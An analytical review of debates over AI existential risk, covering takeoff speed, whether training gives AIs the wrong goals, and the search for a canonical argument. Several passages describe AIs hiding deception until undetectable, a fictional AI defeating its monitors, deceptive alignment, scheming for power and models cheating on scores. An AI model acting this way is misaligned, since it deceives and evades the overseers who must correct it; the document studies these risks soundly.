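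In his 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds", Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At 3% growth a year, output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling it in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, so even a "slow" takeoff would mean far faster growth than the world economy has ever had.

Continuous progress can also give one project a large lead if it is fast enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leader is six months ahead of its rival. If capability doubles every two years, the leader's system is about 1.2 times as capable as the rival's. If it doubles every month, the leader's system is 64 times as capable, even without a jump. Adamczewski's point about decisive strategic advantage therefore needs a qualification, since very fast continuous progress could produce such an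 advantage just as a discontinuity could.

Yudkowsky raised a different objection in a discussion of "Takeoff Speeds" (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He accepted that any powerful AI will have slightly weaker predecessors but denied that their effects must be only slightly weaker. An hour before the first nuclear pile became critical, he said, there was a pile that was almost critical. Chimpanzees have most of the biology behind the human brain, but nothing close to a tenth of humanity's effect on the world.

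He applied the same reasoning to deception. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing will expect its operators to catch it, so it will do nothing suspicious until it is certain it can hide everything. Its behaviour will then change suddenly, even if its skill at deception improved gradually. If this is right, developers may never see the clumsy attempts at deception that Garfinkel expected to serve as a warning. But the argument depends on AIs judging their own abilities accurately, since one that overestimated itself would act too early and get caught.

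At that time, Yudkowsky mainly expected the economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until an AI abruptly killed everyone. He also sketched how an AI might secretly rebuild itself into a superintelligence, but stressed that this was only one way smooth technical progress could have abrupt results.

Christiano answered part of this in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. Developers constantly train AIs to do impressive things, and this training would weed out any AI that hid its abilities, so people would see AIs do slightly less impressive things before one could design molecular machines. This is a good reason to expect warning of what AIs *can* do, but a weaker reason to expect warning of what they *would* do, because an AI could show its full skill at every task while waiting for a chance to take control.

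### Takeoff in the four restatements

| Text | Expected takeoff | Conclusion | If progress is slow and continuous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ngo, 2020 | Uncertain pace; one AGI seizes power, or several gain influence | A significant chance of losing control | Still follows, with a lower chance |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | A rapid rise would add to the risk, but is not required | About 5% by 2070 | Still follows, though the figure would be somewhat lower |
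| Yudkowsky, 2022 | Sharp gains in capability | Near-certain death for everyone | Serious danger follows; near-certainty needs more argument |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Pace unclear, and not important to the outcome | Death for everyone, if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods | Disputed |

The procedure supports classing both *AGI safety from first principles* and Carlsmith's report as refinements of the earlier case on this premise. Ngo and Carlsmith relied less on a sudden jump than Bostrom had, described other ways for people to lose control, and reached more modest conclusions. Carlsmith's report also supplied much of the detail that Adamczewski had found missing from arguments about gradual progress.

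Yudkowsky kept the premise of a sudden jump in his 2022 list. In item 15, a rapid gain in capability makes many safeguards fail together. Other items, such as those on the first critical try and on how training can produce the wrong goals, apply at any speed. Without item 15, the list would still describe a serious danger, but Yudkowsky would have less reason to think developers couldn't deal with the problems one at a time.

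### Collier and Harms on having one try

In her review of the 2025 book for the magazine *Asterisk*, Collier argued that Yudkowsky and Soares no longer defend fast takeoff, though their argument still depends on it. They write that "Humanity only gets one shot at the real test." Collier thought this could be true only if present AIs differ so much from a future superintelligence that studying them teaches nothing useful. If progress is continuous, even if fairly fast, she reasoned, developers will get to practise on systems much like the dangerous one, and so will have more than one shot. She also thought Yudkowsky and Soares were using present AIs selectively, as evidence that superintelligence is coming but not as a way to learn how to control it.

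Collier's published review differs from the version Harms quoted in his reply, *Contra Collier on IABIED*. In the quoted version, she complained that the authors don't explain why they expect an "intelligence explosion", an idea she called "load-bearing for everything that follows". In the published review, she left out the "load-bearing" remark and referred instead to "fast takeoff", which is broader because it doesn't require AIs to improve themselves. She also added that Yudkowsky, in response to an earlier version, had denied that his arguments depend on fast takeoff, though she still disagreed with him.

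Harms went through a list of the book's main points by another reviewer, Peter Wildeford. He guessed that Collier thought only the claim about having a single chance needed an intelligence explosion, and he argued that it did not. He asked readers to imagine that astronomers have detected an asteroid heading for Earth, but late. People already have spacecraft and much relevant experience, but they get only one attempt at deflecting it because failure would kill everyone. That remains true however useful their earlier work is.

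Harms agreed that slow progress would help. He compared it to a video game in which the player gains skill by fighting weak enemies before meeting the strongest one. Defeating an AI that tries to take over may teach people something, but it doesn't give them experience with one strong enough to succeed.

He also denied that continuous progress has to be slow. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, extends existing trends and arrives at an intelligence explosion. He saw no reason why only one AI should take off, since several could do so in parallel.

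The asteroid comparison answers the claim that gradual progress gives people several attempts, but it doesn't explain why practice would fall short, which was Collier's other complaint. Harms expected Yudkowsky to answer, much as Bensinger answered MacAskill, that present work falls short because the problem is too hard for a civilisation that can't learn from its worst failures. That may be true, but it is a claim about how hard alignment is and needs separate evidence.

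Clara Collier replied online that her term had been too extreme. She now claimed only that the book's core premise requires "a pretty radical discontinuity between the first AGI and previous systems". She thought gradual progress gave people a real chance of safety, though no guarantee, and authors who say that everyone will die have to rule out that chance.

Collier also objected to Harms's description of the dangerous system as a misaligned superintelligence capable of taking over the world. Such a system can take over by definition, but that doesn't show that every misaligned superintelligence could. A takeover might require biological experiments that take a long time however clever the planner is, and its success would depend on how people and other AIs responded. Collier expected AIs to pass through a wide range of ability in which they surpass human experts but can't defeat humanity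 on their own.

A defender of the book in the same discussion conceded that it "fails to provide an argument that it's certain" that superintelligence would kill everyone, but hoped it would persuade people that superintelligence is extremely dangerous. The defender and Collier barely disagreed on this weaker claim, since Collier had already said she would accept that the chance of death is unacceptably high.

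They did disagree about Sable, the AI in the book's takeover story. Collier said that Sable gains radically new abilities overnight, including the ability to steer its own training and a way of thinking that its monitors can't read. Another participant replied that earlier models in the story had also thought about avoiding retraining, and that three plausible technical advances account for Sable's abilities. This participant considered those advances no more dramatic than the ones that separated GPT-5 from GPT-4. Engineers had also designed Sable to reason in numbers instead of words, so it didn't invent that method itself.

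Another person thought that Collier's point still held after these corrections, because Sable's new way of thinking makes it more capable just as it defeats the monitoring. But they also gave examples of failure that need no leap in ability. A change might scramble an AI's reasoning enough to confuse the monitor without making the AI more capable, or a company might relax its safeguards for a test and leave them relaxed because the AI seemed to behave well.

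### Does practice on weaker systems carry over?

A year before the book appeared, Carlsmith (2024) separated the claims that Collier and Harms would argue about. *On first critical tries in AI alignment* argues that having only one try is not alarming in itself. Anyone who sips from a new bottle of water has one try at finding out whether it is poisoned, but poison is so unlikely that nobody worries. People have also succeeded at very complicated things on the first try, such as landing on the moon, because they had practised in safer conditions that were similar enough. AI would be different if people could not learn enough from the safer cases, which Carlsmith noted is a separate claim.

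Carlsmith also asked whether there has to be a single critical try. One AI might be able to take over alone, or several might be able to do it by coordinating. Many AIs might also seek power independently until people had lost control, either quickly or slowly. A slow process gives people the most opportunity to notice and correct each case. He thought people should try to ensure that no single AI could ever take over, but that it would be harder to prevent a group from having that ability, since people may need some AIs to restrain others. Gradual progress could therefore remove the version of the critical try in the book's Sable story and leave the other versions in place.

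Christiano argues that developers can learn in advance because they can keep training as capability rises, so they don't have to carry alignment from a weak system to a vastly stronger one in a single step. In *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, "lc" made the same point with actual models. The methods that worked on GPT-3 don't need to work on GPT-5.4, provided that the methods for GPT-5.2 can handle the much smaller change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4.

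Small steps help if each is much safer than one large step, but developers then have to get all of them right. Suppose a company makes 20 upgrades, and each has an independent 1% chance of a failure that nobody can correct. The chance of at least one such failure is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

If the chance per upgrade is 5%, the total is about 64%. These numbers are invented, and the chance should fall with each upgrade if people learn from earlier failures. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about whether the chance would fall this way.

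Harms suggested that experience with weaker AIs might mislead, because an AI that clearly can't take over the world gains nothing by planning to. The first AI to plan seriously might therefore also be the first that could succeed. He called this a hard call and said that his argument didn't depend on it. His point and Yudkowsky's example of the AI that waits until it is certain it can hide everything show how good behaviour in weaker systems might not carry over to stronger ones, even if capability rose smoothly. Collier's narrower claim is therefore still too strong, because a change in what an AI has reason to do could have the same effect as her radical discontinuity.

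The record of existing models supports neither side strongly. Collier thought most of their serious failures had been fixable or had resulted from companies' own incentives. For instance, GPT-4's extreme flattery of its users resulted predictably from what its developers had rewarded. Another participant replied that companies had known before release that OpenAI's o3 and some of Anthropic's Claude models cheated to get high scores, and had been unable to fix this in time. This participant expected the problem to shrink as models improved, and doubted that any of these cases had been extremely hard. The cases suggest that alignment methods carry over imperfectly from one model to the next and need a good deal of repair. They can't show how the methods would perform on an AI that could win a conflict with humanity.

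### How fast has takeoff been so far?

Collier recalled Yudkowsky's prediction that AIs would spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but they have spent years in that range. The comparison is imperfect because a single model can outperform experts at some tasks and fail at others that most people find easy, but it still counts against an overnight jump through the human range. In April 2026, "lc" wrote that the sharp gain Yudkowsky had expected hadn't arrived, even though companies were using AI heavily in AI research. A commenter found this unsurprising because models still needed people to direct and check that research.

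People disagree about whether the jump was ever a prediction. One participant in the 2026 discussion remembered objecting, around 2018 or 2019, to stories in which an AI improves itself within days or months before anyone has built anything comparable. Defenders now say their view only allowed for such stories as possibilities. Another participant backed the defenders by citing Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, which they described as neutral about speed and mainly concerned with preparing for the fastest plausible case. But Yudkowsky also wrote in that chapter that he thought sharp jumps were likely, so calling it neutral understates what he expected.

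What comes next depends partly on how much AI research the models can do themselves, and participants in the same 2026 discussion disagreed about this. One thought that models were "really not good at any kind of conceptual research" and did best at work that is easy to check, such as programming. The same person suspected that such work might be enough for AIs to begin improving themselves, whereas alignment research relies more on work that is hard to check. If so, capability research could speed up well before alignment research does, even without a sudden jump in capability.

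Another participant answered that automated safety research had already produced stronger published results than automated capability research. Safety experiments often need less computing power, so an automated researcher can make more attempts on the same budget. The first participant replied that these results were not central examples of the work needed to align a superintelligence. Both were judging the models of spring 2026.

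Early in 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and that Eli Lifland's forecast had moved earlier by a similar amount. The milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Their reasons included results from newly evaluated models and a new version of the research group METR's measure of the length of tasks that models can complete. An earlier date leaves less time to prepare for a fast takeoff, but does not necessarily mean that takeoff will be faster.

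According to a commenter on the 2026 reappraisal, Christiano now thinks a fast takeoff is more likely than not, giving only a 40% chance that takeoff will be slow by his own definition. That definition counts even a smooth takeoff as fast if it is quick enough, so this does not mean he has adopted Yudkowsky's old view.

Progress so far looks fast and fairly continuous. This counts against the old forecast of a sudden jump, but it is only partly reassuring about the danger, because a short takeoff also leaves little time for trial and error and makes a small lead more valuable. Much depends on whether alignment research speeds up too. Christiano has argued that by the time AI can double the pace of AI research, it should also be able to speed up alignment research greatly. That would help only if companies used AI for this purpose and could tell good alignment work from bad.

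### The verdict on the 2025 book

In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an entry in the book's online supplement, MIRI describes several ways AI progress could suddenly speed up. For example, AIs might start building smarter AIs, or a company might find a missing piece like whatever separated humans from other animals. But MIRI also says that takeoff speed doesn't affect the outcome, and that a possible fast takeoff matters because it means people must act soon.

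Yudkowsky and Soares have therefore been open about no longer relying on a jump, so under the procedure this premise counts as weakened rather than rewritten. They then have to show that their conclusion still follows. They have a good argument that superintelligence would be very dangerous even after slow, continuous progress. To establish near-certain extinction, they also need to show that years of practice on weaker AIs would not be enough to prevent it. They support this mainly with comparisons to other kinds of engineering and a list of past surprises.

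Researchers can test parts of their claim about practice on existing systems, so it isn't ad hoc. They could check whether alignment methods developed on one generation of models fail more often on the next, and whether models behave worse when they have good reason to think nobody will catch them. If methods kept working across many generations and models behaved no worse in that situation, near-certainty would be harder to defend, although the first AI able to take over could still be an exception.

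## Did the reason for expecting the wrong goals change after language models?

Even a superintelligence that arrives gradually is dangerous if it has the wrong goals. Before 2020, the main reason for expecting wrong goals was that nobody knew how to write human values down for a machine. Companies then built language models that could discuss right and wrong roughly as sensibly as most people, yet Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI remained about as pessimistic as before. Some critics suspect that the old reason failed and a different one took its place.

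People in this dispute often treat three claims as one. The *ignorance claim* is that an AI will not know what humans value. The *specification claim* is that nobody can supply an objective that captures what humans value. The *motivation claim* is that a trained AI will know what humans value but will not be motivated by it. A chatbot that gives sensible moral advice refutes the ignorance claim, at least for chatbots. It is weaker evidence against the specification claim, and it may be no evidence against the motivation claim, since a con artist can give sensible moral advice too.

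### What the older texts claimed

Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes a fictional device called the Outcome Pump. It contains a tiny time machine that resets time until a chosen outcome occurs. The user can set the chance of a reset for each outcome. If heads has a 99% chance of a reset and tails has a 1% chance, a fair coin will come up tails 99 times in 100.

In the story, the user's mother is trapped in a burning building. The device doesn't accept English, so the user scans her photograph and makes a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. If the user rules out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky concluded that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". This is only the specification claim, because the device has no mind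 that could misunderstand the user and does exactly what the user specified.

A year later, Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* answered Hibbard's objection that a superintelligence could surely tell a real smile from a molecular smiley face. A 256-by-256-pixel black-and-white picture has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible pictures. A concept such as "smile" sorts every picture into one of two groups, so the number of possible concepts is 2 raised to the power of 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶. Each labelled example only halves the number of concepts that still fit. What a machine learns from examples therefore depends almost entirely on how it generalises, and it may not generalise as its makers would.

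Yudkowsky added that past examples may contain no information about some moral questions. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece would not teach a machine whether switching off a brain-damaged patient's life support is murder. Friendly AI was his name for AI with good goals, and he wrote that "the real problem of Friendly AI is one of communication", whereas novices think the difficulty is forcing an AI to obey. He was writing about what people could convey to an AI during its "childhood", before it became powerful. This comes close to an ignorance claim, but only about early AIs.

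Yudkowsky's 2011 paper "Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI" reused the burning building example and attributed the problem to the machine's utility function. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* has the fullest version of this argument. Bostrom accepted that a superintelligence told to make people happy might know that its programmers didn't mean for it to put electrodes in people's brains. It would still do so, because it would be pursuing the goal they had written rather than the one they had intended. He also thought programmers couldn't wait for the AI to become clever enough to work out what they meant, because by then it would resist any change to its goals.

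So the older authors did expect a superintelligence to understand people. They doubted that anyone could make use of that understanding in time.

### What the restatements claim

In the four restatements, the weight moves from specification to motivation.

| Text | Specification claim | Motivation claim |
|---|---|---|
| *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, 2007 | The main point | Does not arise |
| *Magical Categories*, 2008 | Central: examples cannot convey "good" | Follows from learning the wrong category |
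| Bostrom, 2014 | Central | Follows from a badly written goal |
| Ngo, 2020 | Secondary: a perfect objective would not be enough | Central |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | One cause of trouble: trainers reward proxies | Central, but limited to power-seeking |
| Yudkowsky, 2022 | Kept: human feedback contains systematic errors | Central |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | In the background | Central: training produces strange drives |

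The reason given for the motivation claim also changed. In Bostrom's version, the machine is indifferent to what its makers intended because the goal they wrote left that out. In Ngo's version, the AI may have learned a different goal in training, no matter how good the training objective was. The change is easy to miss because "the AI will know but not care" is a fair summary of both.

### Barnett's argument

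In October 2023, Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger should have become more optimistic after GPT-4. He said repeatedly that they had never expected AIs to misunderstand human values, and he agreed that they had always regarded making an AI care about those values as an extra difficulty.

He claimed that they had considered it both important and hard to produce an explicit function that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would. He thought GPT-4 was close to being such a function. It gives reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally does what users intend, even when their words, taken literally, would allow something else.

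Barnett distinguished having such a value function from having an AI that understands human values. An AI that only understands them might lie about them or stay silent, whereas anyone can use a value function to evaluate an outcome. People could describe an outcome to a future model, ask how good it is, and use the answer to train another AI. He did not think this would make the second AI care about the answers. In the discussion that followed, he gave the general strategy a better than even chance of working, but only if researchers also solved inner misalignment. He listed other problems too, including how to supervise AIs whose work people can't check.

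A year later Barnett still stood by the argument but regretted his careless wording. After the first replies, he had added a paragraph to clarify the distinction, although the original version already contained the main point.

### The replies from MIRI

Yudkowsky answered that since 1996 he had never thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people approve of. He distinguished getting something into an AI's predictive model from getting it into the AI's preferences, and said that MIRI had always been talking about preferences. He compared progress on prediction to making better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The machine would need them, but a lack of them isn't what stops people from building it. On this view, the complexity of human values matters because it adds to the difficulty of putting anything at all into an AI's preferences.

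Much of this was a reply to the ignorance claim, which Barnett had disowned. In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a similar note to the top of *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, denying that the essay had ever predicted that AIs would fail to understand human values. He pointed out that its example is "not about an Artificial Intelligence literally at all". He is right that the essay contains no such prediction. But it opens by sorting genies by power and intelligence, and compares what weaker and stronger ones might do with the same wish. That is hard to read as being only about how complicated human values are.

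Soares cited the abstract of his paper on value learning, where he had written that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions "would not necessarily act as intended". Bensinger went through Barnett's quotations one at a time. After Barnett explained again what he meant by a value function, Bensinger said he now saw how it differed from being good at language, but that MIRI had never considered it an important part of the problem. The two sides do disagree about whether MIRI used to consider it important, and the old texts can help settle that.

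### The quotations in context

Some of the quotations support Barnett less than they first seem to. He cited Soares's remark that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would not be easy. Soares was discussing how to connect an AI's goal to the right part of its own picture of the world, a problem that a chatbot's good moral advice does not solve. His example was an AI that seeks diamonds and identifies them by their carbon atoms. If it later adopts a theory in which the basic particles are protons, neutrons and electrons, its goal may no longer refer to anything.

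Barnett also relied on a 2016 talk in which Yudkowsky imagined an AI built to produce smiles. The AI proposes giving people heroin, so its programmers add a penalty for drugs. It then plans to alter people's brains so that they make their own opiates, and keeps quiet because it knows the programmers would object. As Bensinger pointed out, this AI speaks English and understands its makers well. It is dangerous because they gave it a bad objective. The story therefore supports Barnett's view that the earlier case was concerned with the difficulty of specifying goals, but also Bensinger's view that it didn't assume the AI would be ignorant of what people want.

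The same is true of the technical agenda that MIRI first wrote in 2014. One passage warns that an AI clever enough to figure out the intended goals must also be built to pursue them. The next paragraph calls writing out people's full intentions for a machine "implausible if not impossible, even for simple tasks". Both claims were in print years before GPT-4.

*The Value Learning Problem*, the paper of his own that Soares cited, has an earlier version with a different abstract. In that abstract, Soares warned that a superintelligent machine would act as programmed but that "the fit between human intentions and formal specification could be poor". The 2016 abstract, which contains the sentence about understanding, puts more emphasis on motivation, but this change came too early to be a reaction to chatbots.

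Barnett's best evidence is an Arbital page from around 2017. It describes the central problem of value identification as finding a function that takes a physical description of the universe and returns humanity's true values. According to the page, having such a function "probably solves the whole problem", and nobody had yet made a formal proposal for one that survived criticism. This is hard to reconcile with Bensinger's statement that MIRI never thought such a function important. But that function would have to do much more than GPT-4, which takes a description in words and returns roughly what a thoughtful person might say. Barnett replied that survival can't require meeting so high a standard, since Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that he would settle for an AI that didn't kill everyone.

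The clearest sign of a change is in what Yudkowsky expected to happen before superintelligence. In 2010 someone wrote to him that controlling Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence, and he replied, "Well said." The remark was about the speed of progress, not directly about alignment, but someone who expects machines to master language just before they become unstoppable will not plan to use that mastery to teach them values. Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected GPT-4's command of language so early, before AI could match humans at science. In a separate argument, a critic quoted a line from Yudkowsky about communication. A defender of MIRI, who remembered "knowing but not caring" as a common refrain, accepted the quotation as fair and suggested that the emphasis had shifted between 2008 and 2013.

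The slogan comes from a 2013 essay by Bensinger, "The genie knows, but doesn't care". Barnett read it as a warning that an AI would maximise its given utility function too exactly, against its makers' intentions. Bensinger largely agreed. He said he would have accepted at the time that an AI might understand human values without sharing them, but he didn't think the essay made that point explicitly. He had written it before he joined MIRI, and now found parts of it false or confusing. People who quote the slogan today usually mean that training will instil some other goal, so Popper's warning about altered usage applies.

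A later commenter suggested that nearly everyone had changed their minds between 2007 and 2023. In 2007, people in the field thought that only a superintelligence could put even approximate human values into a usable form, and that it would kill them before they could use the result. By 2023, language models could do this safely. The commenter thought that people easily forget having changed their minds, and that this explained the defensive replies better than dishonesty would.

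This reading fits the texts best. MIRI treated specification as hard and important, and said before language models that understanding would not be enough. Under the comparison procedure, Yudkowsky and Soares kept the motivation claim and weakened the specification claim. Yudkowsky's 2024 note is accurate about the ignorance claim, but it leaves out the mistaken expectation about timing, which had made the specification problem look much harder.

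### Would a good value function help?

Regardless of who is right about the history, GPT-4 should make people more optimistic only if its moral judgement is useful for alignment. Bensinger pointed out that an AI could already have asked a human what was good, and questioned what anyone gains by asking another AI instead. A model can supply judgements quickly and cheaply, which matters because training may require millions of them. It can also consider far more of the relevant detail than a person answering over the telephone could.

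The function may still break down when a powerful AI tries hard to maximise it, and GPT-4 does not refute this version of the specification claim. If a model misjudges one outcome in a million, to use invented numbers, ordinary users will seldom notice. But an AI that searches a billion plans will find about a thousand mistakes, and will prefer any plan that the model wrongly rates as wonderful. Yudkowsky made a related point in item 20 of his 2022 list, which a reader asked about in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*. He argued that a system that learns perfectly from flawed human feedback learns "an unfaithful description of human preferences".

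Another commenter argued that knowledge of human values helps less than it seems to, because it also makes the wrong goals easier to learn. Suppose training favours simple goals, so that each extra bit needed to describe a goal halves its chance of being learned. To use invented numbers again, an AI with a crude picture of the world might need 100 bits to describe the intended goal and 90 to describe an unintended one, while an AI with a better picture might need only 30 and 20. In both cases, the unintended goal is 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as likely to be learned. The commenter thought it unclear whether harmful goals are simpler in this sense. If they aren't, the same arithmetic supports the optimists' view.

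Bensinger and others also repeated the argument from Yudkowsky's list that the world corrects an AI's false beliefs but not its bad values. One reader objected that training corrects whatever its designers choose to penalise. If half the training examples reward decent behaviour, a model that behaves badly gets a lower score, just as it does when it gets a fact wrong. A defender of MIRI's view answered that the AI might be deceptively aligned, behaving decently to serve some other goal, which would leave training nothing to correct. Deceptive alignment requires an AI that already has its own goal and plans well enough to protect it.

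Barnett asked Soares to name something people can do that models would still be unable to do by 2028. Soares proposed training a model only on text from before 1990 and asking it what superintelligent machines ought to do. He doubted it would come up with the kind of indirect answer researchers later devised, such as doing what humanity would want if it knew more and had longer to think. He called this only a loose test of the ability he cared about. It tests originality in moral philosophy, and most humans would also fail it.

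### Collier's charge about "grown, not crafted"

Collier also accused Yudkowsky and Soares of keeping their conclusion while changing the argument for it. In their 2025 book, they argue that because engineers grow AIs rather than craft them, AIs will have strange values nobody chose. But Yudkowsky already expected alien values in 2006, when he assumed that people *would* craft AIs. According to Collier, he thought then that an AI's values would change drastically while it improved itself into a superintelligence. If that is true, how people build the first version hardly matters, and she couldn't see why the book spends a chapter on it.

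Her account of the older argument is incomplete. The smiley-face machine in Yudkowsky's 2006 chapter never changes its values. Its training gave it the wrong ones, which is close to the argument of 2025. In the same chapter, he argued that an AI would try to protect its goals. MIRI did study whether an AI could keep its values while rewriting itself, and Harms still gives a large role to the worry that it might not. Yudkowsky therefore had more than one reason for expecting alien goals, and he has since relied more heavily on the argument about training.

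He had also warned in 2006 against building AI that nobody understands. In his 2023 exchange with critics, he called the arrival of AI through deep learning a "huge update against alignment success" because the method is so opaque. Since he had described the danger of opacity 17 years earlier, he did not invent it to rescue a failing argument.

The newer support also doesn't depend on MIRI's conclusion. Researchers have observed trained systems picking up unintended goals. For example, a game-playing agent kept collecting keys it couldn't use. By Popper's standard, this independent support means the revision is not an ad hoc repair. These observations are good evidence that goals can go wrong, but weaker evidence about whether they will be alien.

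Collier thought modern training counted against the book on this question, because the most capable AIs learn from human writing and their failures so far have had quite understandable causes. The book's example of an AI turning out strange is Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that flew into a jealous rage at a journalist after failing to break up his marriage. Collier found this behavior comprehensible, comparing it to that of a jealous ex-girlfriend. She added that ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in 2025 and was very rarely openly hostile. She agreed that present fixes might fail on more capable systems, but objected that the book describes the faults of present models without mentioning the fixes, and called its thesis "selectively permeable to evidence".

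Nobody can test the motivation claim if bad behaviour always counts for it and good behaviour never counts against it. One researcher raised this problem with Yudkowsky in the discussion of Barnett's post, asking how anyone knew that GPT-4 merely *predicts* human preferences and doesn't have them. Another participant, who sided with MIRI, accepted that current models care about people's preferences to some extent, but thought the real question was whether more powerful models would do so robustly. That participant would become more hopeful if developers could build models that resist jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its rules) without extra filters on inputs and outputs.

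The claim needs evidence of this kind. Other examples would be models that become more faithful to their developers' intentions as they become more capable, or that side with users when training rewards something else. None of these would prove that a superintelligence was safe, but together they would make it less likely that training produces strange drives.

Alien goals might also be less dangerous than Yudkowsky and Soares suppose. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith suggests that AIs with alien motivations could still be reliable enough for real work, even in situations unlike their training. But he thinks that once such AIs are smarter than people, it would be extremely dangerous to depend on them to turn down chances to take power.

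### Looking inside the network

A model's behaviour is indirect evidence of its goals, and researchers would learn more if they could find those goals in the network itself. One reader of Barnett's post argued that AIs are not black boxes, because developers can read and change every number in them. Another replied that developers can have access to the numbers without understanding how they produce an answer. Barnett thought that solving inner misalignment would probably require at least understanding how networks work internally, and in 2023 he didn't think researchers were close to that.

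Without a way to identify a model's goals, developers can't confirm that it holds the values it describes so well. Yudkowsky and Soares can't confirm that it has the strange drives they expect either, since opacity does not show that its goals are bad.

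## Have these texts become a canon?

The dispute over what MIRI used to claim about human values would have been shorter if the field had agreed on one statement of its case. Three of the four restatements had been published by 2023, but people looking for a standard text still couldn't find one.

### The search for a standard text

In 2023 the philosopher David Chalmers asked whether there was a canonical source for "the argument for AGI ruin", preferably with explicit premises and a conclusion. Bensinger replied in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*. He said that people who expect ruin changed their minds gradually in response to many lines of evidence, not because of a neat deduction, and that the evidence that mattered most differs from person to person. He suggested the numbered list from Yudkowsky's 2016 exchange with Caplan as a starting point, then wrote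 his own.

Bensinger's argument has five premises and is about "STEM-level AGI", meaning AI with the basic mental machinery to reason about all the hard sciences as well as people do.

1. Without alignment breakthroughs, such AIs will want to kill all humans if they can, provided that they understand their situation and don't value human survival for its own sake.
2. Without alignment breakthroughs, they won't value human survival for its own sake.
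3. Without breakthroughs in alignment or global coordination, developers will scale up early systems until they understand their situation and are able to kill everyone.
4. If such breakthroughs are very unlikely to come in time, then given the first three premises, early STEM-level AGI will very likely kill everyone.
5. Such breakthroughs are very unlikely to come in time.

"Early" here means within five years of the moment when a developer correctly recognises that it could build such a system within a year.

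Premise 4 states the argument's inference as a premise, and whether it holds depends on the probabilities of the other four. If each has a 90% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all four are true is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, which few people would call "very likely". As with Carlsmith's premises, a shared cause would raise that chance, perhaps to nearly 90%. Bensinger gave no figures, so a reader can't tell which probability he had in mind.

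Bensinger also split the premises into smaller claims. Careless developers may well build dangerous AIs, but his argument also needs the much stronger claim that the most careful developers will fail. He knew of no source that fully captured MIRI's view on the claim that STEM-level AGIs will pursue goals at all, which Ngo had left open in 2020. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* had avoided the word "goals" and argued that almost any plan for reaching a sufficiently difficult outcome is dangerous. Bensinger brought the word back because he expected Chalmers's readers to differ from his own. For the other steps he cited Bostrom's chapter on instrumental convergence, Yudkowsky's early essays on human values and the 2022 list, among many other sources, and said he didn't think there was a single canonical one.

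Katja Grace had met the same difficulty as a critic. To write *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), published through her research project AI Impacts, she first had to put the basic case together from conversations and reading. In her version, superhuman AIs will probably be goal-directed, their goals will probably be bad by human standards, and the future will therefore probably be bad. It allows for both a quick seizure of power, which is Bostrom's route to catastrophe, and a gradual accumulation of resources.

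One weakness Grace found was in the term "goal-directed". Commercial pressure, training and theorems about consistent preferences may each favour something called goal-directedness, but they may not all favour the same thing, or the thing that makes an AI dangerous. She called such problems gaps rather than refutations, and somebody might have filled them in one of the many texts she hadn't read.

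In *What is the current most representative EA AI x-risk argument?*, Barnett (2023) asked the Effective Altruism Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, for the best article, or set of articles, arguing for a greater than 10% chance of an AI catastrophe this century. He was planning a critique, and he disagreed with most of the forum's members about AI on so many points that he wanted a text he could quote and answer.

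People suggested Holden Karnofsky's "Most Important Century" series, an overview of catastrophic risks by Dan Hendrycks, and a paper by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said Yudkowsky's list was definitely not a canonical answer, though it was one of the texts he linked to most often. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, thought no comprehensive article was both up to date and reasonable, but he offered three partial ones. In one of them, a 2022 essay, Ajeya Cotra argued that the easiest path to transformative AI probably leads to an AI takeover unless people take specific countermeasures. Another was Carlsmith's 2023 report "Scheming AIs", about whether AIs will pretend to be aligned during training to gain power later.

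Barnett hesitated over Carlsmith's 2021 report because its original estimate of 5% made it an odd choice to represent people who think the risk is substantial. He also couldn't tell whether Carlsmith had raised the estimate because of new arguments or because he trusted the old ones more. He preferred not to use Yudkowsky's list because MIRI's views had already received more criticism than those of more mainstream researchers. He leaned towards Cotra's essay and "Scheming AIs", which seemed closest to a detailed case that researchers still felt comfortable endorsing.

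Even in these, Barnett didn't quite find the argument he was looking for. Cotra's conclusion depends on the absence of specific countermeasures, and he thought countermeasures were extremely likely. His first impression of "Scheming AIs" was that Carlsmith argued AIs would sometimes lie to get power, but not often or seriously enough to cause a catastrophe. Greenblatt thought this understated the report's case, and he added the missing step. He wrote that powerful AIs are reasonably likely to scheme in ways that current methods can't remove, and that they will succeed in taking over before better methods arrive. He noted that neither claim was trivial. So more than two years after Carlsmith's first report, the closest thing to a representative case was two documents and a forum comment connecting them.

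### Signs that a canon is forming

Ngo designed the original curriculum for AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course, and assigned parts of his own sequence in its opening week. His choice does not show that anyone else considers the sequence standard, but students who start with the course learn the case from a restatement before, or instead of, reading Bostrom.

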